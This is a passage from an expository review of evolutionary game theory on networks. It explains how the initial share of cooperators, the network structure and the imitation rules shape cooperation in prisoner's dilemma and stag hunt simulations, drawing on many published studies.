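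A group of cooperators therefore grows if the members at its edge earn more than the defectors outside, and it does not shrink if the members behind the edge earn more than those defectors. As on the borders in the capital-sharing game, this protection against shrinking is reliable only if players look at all their neighbours.

### Critical temptations and three regimes

Because only the order of the payoffs matters, a small rise in T usually changes nothing. The outcome can change only when T passes a value at which some cooperator and some defector earn the same, which means s₁ = T × s₀, or

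T = s₁ / s₀.

Durán and Mulet, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, derived these critical temptations for random regular graphs. If every player has α neighbours, s₁ and s₀ are whole numbers no larger than α, so only a few of their ratios lie between 1 and 2. For degree 4 these are 4/3 and 3/2. Degree 5 adds 5/4 and 5/3, and for degree 8 there are ten. In their simulations the final share of cooperators jumped at exactly these values, whatever the initial share, and stayed level in between. Pereira, Martinez and Espíndola (2007), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, used the same formula for rings on which each player has several neighbours on either side, so the critical values don't require random links.

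Segovia-Martin's simulations, published two decades after Durán and Mulet's, provide an independent check: on a random regular graph of degree 8, his averages for T = 1.80, 1.85, 1.90 and 1.95 are identical to the last printed digit. For that degree, no critical value lies between 7/4 and 2, so all four values of T should produce the same runs from the same initial conditions.

Durán and Mulet grouped the levels into three regimes.

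In regime I, T is below α/(α − 1), so a cooperator earns more than any defector with fewer cooperating neighbours. Cooperators spread easily, and their final share is steady and the highest for that degree. With eight neighbours, this regime ends at T = 8/7, or about 1.14.

In regime III, where T is above 3/2, a cooperator with three or more cooperating neighbours earns less than a defector with just one fewer such neighbour. Cooperators can rarely convert anyone, and their final share is steady and low.

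Regime II lies between the two. Some edge cooperators earn more than the defectors beside them and others earn less, so players along parts of the edge keep switching strategy, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around a mean. Durán and Mulet found that this fluctuating state depends on the starting arrangement and the particular graph, and does not appear in every run. With four neighbours it did not appear at all, and regime III began at 4/3. They could not derive this exception, but suspected that it arises because a random graph has no spatial arrangement.

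### Why neither strategy takes over completely

Durán and Mulet also argued that neither strategy can drive out the other when players have at least two neighbours. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns α, even if everyone beyond them defects. On a random regular graph, which has hardly any short loops, each defector bordering this group usually has only one neighbour in it and earns T. Since T is below 2 and α is at least 2, the outer cooperators keep copying the one in the middle.

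Defectors are even safer. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns αT, more than any of its neighbours can earn, so it never switches and all its neighbours copy it. In regime I, defection spreads no further. Each new defector has α − 1 cooperating neighbours and earns T(α − 1), which is less than the α points earned by cooperators two steps further out, so the players in between copy those cooperators and keep cooperating. Once T exceeds α/(α − 1), the new defectors earn more than those cooperators, and the next layer defects too. On a network without short loops, the layer after that then defects as well. A single defector can therefore turn most of a nearly full population of cooperators into defectors, which is one reason a very high initial share gives little lasting advantage outside regime I.

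Raghunandan and Subramanian (2012), in *Sustaining Cooperation on Networks*, proved a related result for populations that start close to full cooperation. They turned a small random fraction of the players into defectors and asked how many of these defectors had a cooperating neighbour who earned more. If a fixed fraction of the players have a limited number of neighbours, some fraction of the population always keeps defecting, however large the network. The same holds on Erdős–Rényi graphs.

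However, Durán and Mulet's argument for cooperators shows only that a complete group survives once it exists, and a finite population may never contain one.

### When the start matters on random regular graphs

Durán and Mulet tested each degree with initial shares of cooperators from 20 to 90 percent, in steps of ten points. They did this for one value of T in regime I, for T = 5/4 and for T = 5/3. At degrees 2, 3 and 4, the final share depended strongly on the initial share. From about degree 5 or 6, the final share was the same for every initial share tested.

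The only exception they mention is at T = 5/4, where runs that started with 20 percent cooperators did not reach the same final share as the others. They attribute this to the limited size of their networks, and the section on seeds below gives some support for this.

For T = 5/3, the agreement between different initial shares is weaker evidence than it looks. In regime III, nearly all cooperators disappear at high degree, so every curve ends close to zero. On an ordinary plot, a final share of 0.4 percent looks the same as one of exactly zero, though cooperation has survived only in the first case.

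Durán and Mulet explain the effect of degree by counting neighbours. When players have more neighbours, more of those neighbours cooperate, so everyone earns more, which benefits whichever strategy has the advantage in that regime. This explains why the final share of cooperators rises with degree in regime I and falls in regime III, but not why it stops depending on the initial share. To explain that, it helps to consider a case where the initial share matters a great deal and the mathematics can be worked out in full.

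### Two neighbours each

If everyone has two neighbours, the network is a ring or several separate rings. A defector next to a cooperator earns at least T, which is more than 1. A cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1. So no defector ever has a cooperating neighbour who earned more. Defectors therefore never switch, and the share of cooperators cannot rise.

As in the circle of twelve people, only runs of three or more cooperators can last, because the two at the ends need a cooperator between them who earns 2. A defector next to the run earns only T if its other neighbour also defects, and the cooperator at that end then keeps cooperating. A defector between two cooperators earns 2T, and both of them defect. A lone defector thus becomes a group of three and then stops spreading.

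If a run loses an end member, it survives only if at least three cooperators remain. Adding up all the possible runs for an initial share p, Durán and Mulet obtained the final share

p³(3 − 8p + 13p² − 12p³ + 7p⁴ − 2p⁵).

The formula is easier to read when factored:

p³(3 − 2p) × (1 − p + p²)².

The first part, p³(3 − 2p), is the fraction of all players who start in a run of three or more cooperators. The second part accounts for losses at the two ends of a run. Each end keeps its last member with probability 1 − p and loses it with probability p. If an end loses a member, the run must begin with one more cooperator to finish at the same length, which introduces a second factor of p.

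| Initial share | In runs of three or more at the start | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 87% | 72% |

Vilone, Sánchez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2010), in *Random topologies and the emergence of cooperation*, simulated the ring starting with 50 percent cooperators and found a final share of about 0.143 for every T between 1 and 2. Their approximation gave 0.156. Durán and Mulet's formula gives 0.141, which is closer because it counts the losses at the ends exactly.

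The initial share matters so much on this ring because groups of cooperators can survive but never grow. They can grow if each player has two neighbours on each side. At the border between a long run of cooperators and a long run of defectors, the first defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T. One of them, the second cooperator from the border, has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. If T is below 3/2, the defector copies that player, and the cooperators gain one player at the border every round. From the same 50 percent start, with T = 1.05, Vilone and colleagues found a final share of cooperators of about 96 percent.

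A population that ends with 14 percent cooperators when each player has two neighbours ends with 96 percent when each has four. With two neighbours, the final share depends on how many cooperators start in runs of three or more. A few growing runs can convert nearly everyone when players have four neighbours, and the number of such runs matters much less.

### When some players have many more neighbours

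Durán and Mulet repeated their simulations on Erdős–Rényi graphs, where degrees vary around a mean. These graphs have more critical temptations, because a player with 15 neighbours adds fractions such as 15/14 and 15/11. Larger networks contain players with higher degrees and so have more critical temptations, and the distinct levels give way to a continuous decline. Durán and Mulet found no regime I or III on these graphs, only a share of cooperators that keeps fluctuating. With a mean degree of 6, this share stayed higher than on the random regular graph throughout the range of T.

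The effect of the initial share depended on T. At T = 1.01, the final share did not depend on the initial share once the mean degree reached 5, much as on random regular graphs. At T = 5/3, the final share was highly sensitive to the initial share.

The initial payoffs suggest why. If a share p of the nodes cooperate at the start, a cooperator with D neighbours earns about pD, and a defector with d neighbours earns about Tpd. The cooperator therefore earns more if D is greater than Td, whatever the value of p. At T = 5/3, a cooperator with 12 neighbours earns more than a typical defector with 6. Raghunandan and Subramanian reached a similar condition in their proof: a network can restore nearly full cooperation only if the ratio of the highest degree to the lowest exceeds T.

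When T is high, then, cooperation needs well-connected cooperators to survive. Each well-connected player starts as a cooperator with a probability equal to the initial share, and one that starts as a defector converts its neighbours just as effectively. More initial cooperators therefore mean more places where cooperation can last. When T is close to 1, groups of cooperators without a well-connected member can grow too, so it matters less if some well-connected players start as defectors. Durán and Mulet observed that well-connected cooperators resist defection at high T and can become starting points for cooperation, but they did not test whether this explains the effect of the initial share.

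Hofmann, Chakraborty and Sycara (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, provide more direct evidence from scale-free networks, where the differences in degree are much larger. They ran copy-the-best with T = 1.2, starting with 10 to 90 percent cooperators. Runs ended with a share of cooperators that was either near zero or very high. The best-connected player was cooperating in every run that ended high and defecting in every run that ended very low.

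Cooperation hardly ever increased on the random networks that Hofmann and colleagues used, but this does not necessarily contradict Durán and Mulet's results at low T. Hofmann and colleagues linked each pair of 750 players with a probability of 0.05, which gives a mean degree of about 37, and mutual defection earned each player 0.1. A defector surrounded by 37 other defectors thus earned 3.7, while a cooperator in the same position earned nothing. With that many neighbours, T = 1.2 is also far above α/(α − 1), the limit of regime I on a regular graph.

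### Eight neighbours each

Segovia-Martin's study gives the most detailed account of what survives on a random regular graph. He placed 10,000 players on a single graph of degree 8, made each a cooperator with probability one half, and ran 1,000 starting arrangements for each value of T. He stopped each run after about 100 rounds and sorted the remaining groups by shape.

| T | Average final share | What remained |
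|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 92% | one large group |
| 1.15 | 64% | one or two changing groups |
| 1.20 | 50% | a few changing groups |
| 1.30 | 43% | about nine changing groups |
| 1.35 to 1.45 | 19 to 21% | 150 to 180 changing fragments |
| 1.50 | 7% | fragments and a few stars |
| 1.55 | 0.3% | nothing stable in most runs |
| 1.80 to 1.95 | 0.4% | two or three stars |
| 2.00 | 0.03% | nothing stable in most runs |

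These results fit the three regimes well. The final share of cooperators is high and steady up to 8/7, unsettled between 8/7 and 3/2, and close to zero above 3/2.

At high T, the most common surviving group is a star, a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate. The central cooperator, or hub, earns 8, the outer cooperators earn 1 each, and the defectors beyond them earn T, so the outer cooperators keep copying the hub. The next most common group has two linked hubs with fourteen outer cooperators between them. From T = 1.65 upwards, these two shapes make up at least about four fifths of the stable groups.

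The results at T = 1.55 also show the gap in the argument that cooperators can never disappear. Segovia-Martin counted an average of 0.3 stable groups per run, so at least two thirds of the runs had none, even with 10,000 players.

#### What other starts would give

All of these runs started at 50 percent. A first guess at the effect of other starts comes from counting the stars that are complete at the outset. A star needs nine cooperators in the right places, so the expected number is 10,000 × p⁹:

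| Initial share | Complete stars expected at the start |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 40% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.005 |

If these stars were the only structures that could survive, a population that started with 20 percent cooperators would almost always lose them all at high T. The initial share probably has a much smaller effect than that.

When half the players start as cooperators, most of the stars that are complete at first don't stay complete. At T = 1.8, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 9, more than the hub, and an outer cooperator next to such a defector will switch to defection. About half of the defectors around a star have that many cooperating neighbours at the start. On the eight-neighbour lattice, the same initial share gives about 20 complete three-by-three blocks, but Segovia-Martin found an average of 0.05 at the end of a run.

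Incomplete stars can also fill up. Suppose a hub has m cooperating neighbours, and one of its defecting neighbours touches q cooperators, including the hub. By Segovia-Martin's inequality, the hub earns more than this defector if

m > qT.

If no other cooperators are nearby, q is 1 and two cooperating neighbours are enough for any T below 2, so three cooperators in a row can turn into a complete star in a single round. Segovia-Martin puts the minimum at three neighbours, but his own results support two, since rows of three appear among his stable groups at T = 2.00. At that value, the hub and the defectors around it earn the same, and nobody switches.

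The roughly fifteenfold drop in the final share from T = 1.95 to T = 2.00 supports the same conclusion. A complete star on its own is equally stable at both values, so most of the stars that survive at T = 1.95 must have been incomplete at some point and then filled up.

When 20 percent of players start as cooperators, both cooperators and the defectors they compete with have fewer cooperating neighbours. Among 10,000 players, about 2.3 cooperators would start with exactly six cooperating neighbours. At T = 1.8, such a cooperator earns 6, while a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 5.4. Most of the neighbouring defectors would have three or fewer, so on average about 1.7 of these cooperators would survive the first round. Some could then rebuild a star as the other cooperators around them disappeared.

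That is not far below the two or three stars that survive from a 50 percent start. The estimate is rough because it covers the hubs for only one round and leaves out those with four or five cooperating neighbours. Running the same simulations from 10, 20 and 30 percent would answer the question.

### Seeds, and how large the network must be

These cases suggest that the initial share of cooperators matters mainly because it affects the chance of having at least one seed, a group of cooperators that is able to grow. Runs that start with one seed or a hundred may end with nearly the same share of cooperators, because growth stops only where defectors keep defecting, and that depends on T and the network.

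Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found this pattern in *The topological issues of cooperation* when they compared initial shares of 10 and 50 percent cooperators. They used regular networks of 1,000 to 10,000 players with four, six or eight neighbours each, and a harsher game in which a cooperator loses T − 1 to each defecting neighbour. Cooperators always survived from 50 percent. From 10 percent, they died out in some runs, but in the others the final share followed much the same pattern as from 50 percent. This result also makes Durán and Mulet's explanation of the 20 percent exception plausible, because a few runs with no seed would pull down the average.

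Kuperman and Risau-Gusman also worked out what a seed looks like at low T. On an eight-neighbour lattice, three cooperators always disappear, because some defector touches two or three of them at once and earns too much. Four in a square spread across the whole lattice. The chance that a random start contains at least one such square is about

1 − (1 − p⁴)ᴺ,

where N is the number of players. From a 10 percent start, this gives 10 percent for 1,000 players and 63 percent for 10,000. From 20 percent, it gives 80 percent for 1,000 players and near certainty for 10,000.

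In their simulations, cooperators took over less often than this, because other cooperators nearby can destroy a seed. If two defectors on opposite sides of a square each also touch a cooperator outside it, they earn enough to make the square collapse.

On a random regular graph, three linked cooperators can grow into a star, but the star usually stops there. It grows further only if a link joins two of its outer cooperators, or joins one of them to an outer cooperator of another star. The players at both ends of such a link each have two cooperating neighbours and can convert their other neighbours. With six stars among 10,000 players of degree 8, Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's formula gives a 59 percent chance of at least one such link. They estimate that a group of about 100 would then be large enough to keep growing on its own.

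The initial share of cooperators can lose its influence even when cooperation does not spread to the whole population. *Necessity and Chance* describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May on a square lattice where groups of cooperators and defectors keep expanding, colliding and breaking up. The share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all initial shares.

If groups of cooperators survive but don't grow, the final share of cooperators still depends on the initial share, however many groups there are. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) proves an upper limit on the chance that a ring starts without a run of a given length. With 20 percent cooperators at the start, the chance that there is no run of three is at most 7 percent for 1,000 players and practically zero for 10,000. Yet the ring ends with 1.5 percent cooperators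 from that start and 14 percent from a 50 percent start. A larger ring has proportionally more surviving runs, so the final share stays the same.

Where seeds grow, the range of initial shares over which the curve is flat widens slowly as the population increases. On average, the lattice contains one square of four cooperators at an initial share of 18 percent with 1,000 players, 10 percent with 10,000 and 3 percent with a million. If a seed needed nine cooperators, going from 10,000 players to a million would lower that share only from 36 to 22 percent. In an infinite population, any initial share above zero would provide seeds, so a threshold caused only by a lack of seeds would disappear. With a few thousand players, that threshold can easily lie within the range of initial shares that researchers test.

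## Copying with a probability that depends on the payoff gap

Under the copy-the-best rule, a star of cooperators survives because each outer player sees that the hub earns the most. Under proportional imitation, a player looks at only one random neighbour per round, and most of an outer player's neighbours are defectors. Suppose a star of degree 8 is surrounded by defectors, with S = 0 and T = 1.5. Each outer cooperator earns 1, and its seven neighbours outside the star earn 1.5 each. It picks one of those seven with probability 7/8 and then copies with probability 0.5/12, so its chance of defecting is about 3.6 percent per round. With eight outer players, the first defection comes after about four rounds on average. The player who defected may later pick the hub, which still earns 7, and cooperate again.

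The edges of a group therefore keep changing, and a group that would last forever under copy-the-best can die out by chance.

### Thresholds and plateaus on random graphs

Poncela and colleagues used this rule in the prisoner's dilemma with S = 0, on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs of 4,000 players with a mean degree of 4. The scale-free graphs grew by adding players, each linked to two earlier ones.

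On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, they plotted the final share of cooperators against the initial share for T = 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. As mentioned earlier, these curves rise and then level off, with a threshold when T is high enough. The threshold depends on T, and the final share levels off at a lower initial share when T is lower. The plateau is almost perfectly flat and begins long before the initial share reaches 100 percent.

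They also compared initial cooperator shares of 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent over a range of T. At low T, all four led to nearly the same final share. As T rose, the final share fell more slowly in populations that started with more cooperators. Durán and Mulet had found a similar pattern on Erdős–Rényi graphs under copy-the-best.

The scale-free graphs have no threshold. Wherever T allows both strategies to coexist, the final share rises above zero as soon as there are any initial cooperators. The plateau slopes slightly upwards, so extra initial cooperators still raise the final share a little. The initial share affects the final share over the whole range of T, not only at the upper end. Larger differences in degree therefore help cooperation to survive and make its final level depend more on the initial share.

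The threshold on the Erdős–Rényi graphs could partly reflect the size of the network. Each point is an average, so it may combine runs in which cooperators survived with runs in which they died out. If so, the threshold would be the initial share above which cooperators have a fair chance of surviving the first rounds, and it would probably fall as the network grew. Poncela's group tried networks of up to 10,000 players and saw no qualitative change, but a slow decline would be hard to see over such a small range.

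*The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading* (Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour, 2026) combines the Fermi rule with a disease that cooperation helps contain. On Erdős–Rényi graphs of 1,000 players with a mean degree of 4, cooperation died out in some runs and survived in others with identical settings. In larger networks, it died out less often, and a narrower range of settings produced both outcomes.

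### Permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and switchers

To find out where the dependence on the start comes from, Poncela and colleagues sorted the players by what they did after the first 10,000 or more rounds. Permanent cooperators always cooperated, permanent defectors always defected, and switchers did both. The final share is then

permanent cooperators + switchers × the fraction of time they cooperate,

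where both groups are shares of the population.

If a population has both permanent cooperators and permanent defectors, switchers must separate the two groups. A permanent cooperator can't be next to a permanent defector, because one would earn more and the other would eventually copy it. The only exception is an exact tie in payoffs, which most values of T rule out.

On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, the number of permanent cooperators did not depend on the initial share at any value of T. Starting with more cooperators produced more switchers and fewer permanent defectors. For example, if 1 percent of players always cooperated and switchers cooperated half the time, the final share of cooperators would be 16 percent with 30 percent switchers and 31 percent with 60 percent switchers.

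The network determines where permanent cooperators can exist. At high T, Poncela's group found them in closed rings. Each member of a ring has at least two cooperating neighbours and earns at least 2, which is more than a defector outside can earn from a single cooperator when T is below 2. In a group without a closed ring, the members at the ends have only one cooperating neighbour. They earn 1, less than a neighbouring defector, so they will eventually copy it.

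Even a ring is safe only if the defectors around it have few other cooperators to exploit. A member with c cooperating neighbours is in danger if a defector next to it has more than c/T cooperating neighbours. At T = 1.5, a member with two cooperating neighbours is in danger from a defector that also has two, but not from a defector that has only one.

Short rings are rare in an Erdős–Rényi graph. With a mean degree of 4, the expected numbers are about 11 rings of three players and 32 of four, however large the network. Once cooperators occupy a suitable ring, they stay there. Switchers can fill such a ring at any time during the thousands of rounds before measurement, which probably explains why a low initial share leads to as many permanent cooperators as a high one.

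The evidence for this independence is weaker at high T. Between T = 1.4 and 1.6, fewer than 1 percent of players are permanent cooperators whatever the initial share, so differences would be hard to see. In this range, the initial share also clearly affects the final share, and almost all the cooperation comes from switchers.

The initial share probably affects the number of permanent defectors because part of the network can lose all its cooperators. Players there then have only defectors to copy until cooperation spreads back in from outside. With more initial cooperators, this should happen in fewer parts of the network. Consistent with this, the permanent defectors on Erdős–Rényi graphs formed more separate groups when the initial share was higher.

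On the scale-free graphs, the number of permanent cooperators depended moderately on the initial share when T was below 1.7 and hardly at all when it was above. Below 1.7, permanent cooperators varied widely in how many neighbours they had. Above 1.7, every player over a certain degree was a permanent cooperator, and almost no player under that degree was. Whatever the initial share, the permanent cooperators formed a single connected group that included the players with the most neighbours. Those in the group's interior had no contact with switchers and gave the members at its edge a steady source of payoff.

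Permanent defectors gain nothing from being together. When a defector earns a lot, its neighbours tend to copy it, and its income then falls. Starting with more defectors led to more permanent defectors and fewer switchers on both the scale-free and the Erdős–Rényi graphs.

Poncela's group also simulated networks between the two types and found that cooperation increased smoothly as the degrees became more unequal. All these runs started with 50 percent cooperators, so it remains unclear how the threshold disappears between the Erdős–Rényi graph and the scale-free one.

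### The stag hunt from three initial shares

Roca and colleagues studied the whole S–T square of the prisoner's dilemma on lattices and random regular graphs, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, and found that proportional imitation does little for cooperation in most of it. The stag hunt, by contrast, already has a threshold in a fully mixed population, and a network can move that threshold.

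Roca's group compared initial cooperator shares of one third, one half and two thirds on an eight-neighbour lattice of 10,000 players. Under proportional imitation, starting with more cooperators shifted the boundary between games that ended in full cooperation and games that ended in full defection towards harsher games. For all three initial shares, more games ended in full cooperation on the lattice than in a fully mixed population. Under copy-the-best, the boundary was the same for all three shares.

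#### Local and global shares

On a lattice, a player's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its neighbours, not directly on the share in the whole population. When S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the threshold for a fully mixed population is 0.65, so one that starts with 50 percent cooperators ends in full defection. But Roca's group found that the same game, played on a lattice with proportional imitation, reached full cooperation from the same starting share.

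With these payoffs, a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours out of eight earns 4.7, while a defector with six earns 3.9. With five, the defector earns slightly more. Cooperation therefore has the advantage in places where at least six of a player's eight neighbours cooperate. How common such places are in a random arrangement depends strongly on the initial share:

| Initial share | Players with six or more cooperating neighbours |
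|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2% |
| 1/2 | 14% |
| 2/3 | 47% |

In the simulations, cooperators disappeared during the first rounds where their local share was low and converted the defectors around them where it was high. The population could then reach full cooperation even though its initial global share of cooperators was below the threshold for a fully mixed population.

Such pockets can spread because the eight-neighbour lattice has many triangles. A player who copies a cooperator there is usually also next to several of that cooperator's neighbours. Most of them cooperate too, so the new cooperator starts with a high share of cooperating neighbours. On a random regular graph, which has hardly any triangles, the new cooperator can count on only one cooperating neighbour, the one it copied. Roca's group found a much weaker effect on these graphs, and it shrank further as the degree increased. The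 four-neighbour lattice, which has no triangles either, behaved much like a random regular graph of degree 4.

In the snowdrift game, the same difference between local and global shares reduces cooperation. Players stop gaining from switching strategy when their local share is near x_e, the fully mixed equilibrium. If the local shares are higher than the global share, the global share settles below x_e.

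#### Why the boundary stays fixed under copy-the-best

Consider a straight border on the eight-neighbour lattice, with cooperators on one side and defectors on the other. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5 + 3S. The defector opposite has three and earns 3T. Under copy-the-best, the cooperators advance if 5 + 3S is greater than 3T, or

T − S < 5/3.

The initial share does not appear in this condition, and about 94 percent of the stag hunt square satisfies it. In those games, cooperation requires only a group of cooperators that can grow. Roca and colleagues put the minimum at a two-by-three block, and a random start with one third cooperators contains about 27 of these on average.

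The same payoffs have a different effect under proportional imitation because the players on a border don't all switch together. With S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a border cooperator earns 3.05 and a border defector 1.95, so the defector switches with a probability of about 3 percent per round. If it is the first to switch, it has five defecting neighbours and earns −0.25, while the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours and earn 2.6. It then switches back with a probability of about 8 percent per round.

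The border therefore becomes ragged, and a small group of cooperators can shrink even though a straight border would favour it. Larger groups are less likely to shrink, and a higher initial share provides more of them. In a much larger lattice, large enough groups would also appear at lower initial shares, so the boundary might move less than it did among 10,000 players.

These simulations also contradict an earlier study by Christoph Hauert, which reported that spatial structure evens out differences in the initial share. Roca and colleagues point out that Hauert stopped his runs after 48 rounds, but populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle under rules that involve chance. Near the boundary, clusters of cooperators may grow very slowly before they fill the lattice.

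### Calculating the threshold on a random regular graph

As Roca's group lowered β in the Fermi rule from 10 to 1 and then to 0.1, making payoffs matter less, the outcomes on the eight-neighbour lattice came closer to those of a fully mixed population. In the limit where payoffs have only a slight effect, called weak selection, researchers can calculate the threshold on a random regular graph.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, showed that under weak selection, a game on a very large random regular graph follows the same replicator equation as in a fully mixed population, but with two changed payoffs. S becomes S + Δ and T becomes T − Δ, where Δ depends on the game, the degree k and the copying rule. The threshold in the stag hunt is then

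(S + Δ) / (S + T − 1).

Ohtsuki and Nowak worked out Δ for several rules. Pairwise comparison is the Fermi rule with a small β. In death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances that rise slightly with their payoffs. In social terms, a player gives up its strategy and copies one of its neighbours. In the rule they call imitation, the player's own strategy also competes, so the player may keep it. This rule differs from both copy-the-best and proportional imitation.

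With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0, their formulas become:

- Pairwise comparison: Δ = (1 + S − T) / (k − 2)
- Imitation: Δ = [k + 3 + 3(S − T)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)]
- Death-birth: Δ = (k + 1 + S − T) / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

For the stag hunt with S = −0.4 and T = 0.5, on a random regular graph of degree 4, they give:

| Rule | Δ | New S | New T | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
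| Fully mixed population | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.444 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.45 | 0.389 |
| Imitation | 0.307 | −0.093 | 0.193 | 0.103 |
| Death-birth | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.09 | none |

Under death-birth updating, the new S is just above zero. This turns the stag hunt into a harmony game, so cooperation takes over from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. The result is narrow, because a threshold reappears if the original S falls below about −0.41.

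Roca and colleagues reproduce these formulas but swap the labels for imitation and death-birth, which would also swap the last two thresholds in the table. The original labels are correct. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) derived the death-birth case separately in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. In this example, their result makes the expected growth of cooperation proportional to 9p + 0.1, where p is the current share of cooperators. This is positive for every p, so death-birth has no threshold.

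#### Pair approximation

Both derivations use pair approximation, which tracks how many cooperators there are and how often they are linked to cooperators and to defectors. It assumes that, once a player's own strategy is known, the strategies of its neighbours are independent of one another. The approximation works less well on a lattice than on a random regular graph, where it works well because a player's neighbours are rarely connected by a short path that avoids the player.

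Under weak selection, copying is almost random, so the overall share p changes slowly. The arrangement of cooperators around individual players settles much faster. Copying makes neighbours more alike, and on average the share of cooperators becomes

p + (1 − p)/(k − 1) among a cooperator's neighbours,

p − p/(k − 1) among a defector's neighbours.

At degree 4, if 40 percent of the population cooperates, 60 percent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate but only 27 percent of a defector's do.

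For pairwise comparison, the threshold follows from the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector who are linked to each other. Each has three other neighbours. On average, 2p + 1 of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperate, and 2p of the defector's. The defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both have 2p + 1 cooperating neighbours out of four. Cooperation gains if this local share, (2p + 1)/4, is above the fully mixed threshold of 0.444, which requires p to be above 0.389.

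For any degree above 2, the same argument turns a fully mixed threshold x_e into

(k x_e − 1) / (k − 2).

Under pairwise comparison, a sparse random network moves the threshold further from one half. For example, with S = −0.6 and T = 0.5, the threshold is 0.545 in a fully mixed population. On a random network of degree 4, pairwise comparison raises it to 0.591, while death-birth updating lowers it to 0.191. Whether this network makes cooperation easier or harder to establish therefore depends on how the players copy.

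Death-birth updating favours cooperation because the two competitors are neighbours of the player who died but usually not of each other. The defector can usually no longer exploit the cooperator it competes with, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. In the example above, this is just enough for cooperation to spread when cooperators are very rare. If the player who died was a defector, the competing cooperator earns −0.2 on average and the competing defector earns 0. If the player who died was a cooperator, the competing cooperator earns 1.2 and the competing defector 0.5. The first case is three times as common, but the payoff gap in the second is more than three times as large, so cooperation gains slightly.

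#### What the correction does to other games

The correction can also create a threshold in a game that has none in a fully mixed population. Ohtsuki and Nowak give two prisoner's dilemmas that both end in full defection in a fully mixed population, and place them on a random regular graph of degree 3 with death-birth updating. In the first, which corresponds to S = −1.14 and T = 1.14, cooperation takes over if the initial share is above 5/7 (71 percent) and dies out below it. In the second, with S = −0.25 and T = 1.75, the share of cooperators settles at 50 percent from any mixed start. Pairwise comparison cannot produce either outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, because Δ is then always negative and makes both payoffs less favourable to cooperation.

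As the degree increases, Δ shrinks towards zero and the thresholds approach their fully mixed values. Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to be a good approximation on many networks with unequal degrees, but could not prove it. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, later derived a version for networks made up of communities in which everyone has the same degree.

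The thresholds apply to networks large enough for even weak selection to outweigh chance. In smaller networks, the average final share of cooperators can stay close to the initial share. One example is the same stag hunt at degree 4, with 100 players, death-birth updating and payoffs that count for only one part in a thousand of a player's success. When half the players start as cooperators, the formula that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived for finite networks predicts full cooperation in 51.4 percent of runs.

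### When cooperation changes the payoffs

A sparse random network can also remove a threshold when selection is strong. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, studied a model in which each link is either depleted or rich, depending on how its two players have behaved. On a depleted link, the players face a harmony game, in which two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 3. On a rich link, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 4.

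When a link comes up for an update, its state changes with these probabilities:

| Link between | Depleted to rich | Rich to depleted |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A cooperator and a defector | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Two defectors | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Cooperation tends to make links rich, and rich links reward defection. Defection tends to deplete links, and depleted links reward cooperation.

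To test whether the initial share of cooperators matters, Betz and colleagues used initial shares of 1 percent and of 10 to 90 percent in increments of ten. In 70 percent of steps, they updated a random player's links. In the other 30 percent, a random player could copy a neighbour with a probability given by the Fermi rule with β = 5, based on average payoffs per link.

In a fully mixed population of 1,000, cooperation died out when its initial share was 20 percent or less and took over when it was 40 percent or more. At 30 percent, either could happen. On a random regular graph of degree 10 with 10,000 players, cooperation increased from every initial share, even 1 percent. On a random regular graph of degree 4, the share of cooperators moved towards the same intermediate level wherever it started.

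In a fully mixed population, however, the feedback does not produce an intermediate level, and a rough calculation suggests why. If links change much faster than strategies, one can average the payoffs over the time that each kind of link spends in each state. Two cooperators then earn 3.55 each and two defectors 0.60 each, while a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0.56 and the defector earns 3.44. Cooperating is therefore slightly better against a cooperator and defecting is slightly better against a defector, as in a stag hunt. The threshold of this average game is 0.31, close to what the simulations show.

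For this average game, the weak-selection formula for pairwise comparison would lower the threshold to 0.26 at degree 10 and 0.11 at degree 4, but would not remove it. The threshold must therefore disappear because of something the calculation leaves out, such as strong selection or the delay before a link responds to a change of strategy. The stag hunt advantages are only 0.10 and 0.04 points, so a small effect could cancel them.

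Betz and colleagues developed a pair approximation that includes both of these effects. It tracks the state of each link together with the strategies at its two ends, and it does not assume weak selection. It correctly predicted that cooperation would increase from every start at degree 10 and move to an intermediate level at degree 4, although the simulations at degree 4 changed more slowly than predicted. It gives the same prediction for a square lattice with four neighbours per player as for the random regular graph of degree 4, but the lattice simulations agreed with it less well, as expected on a network with many short loops.

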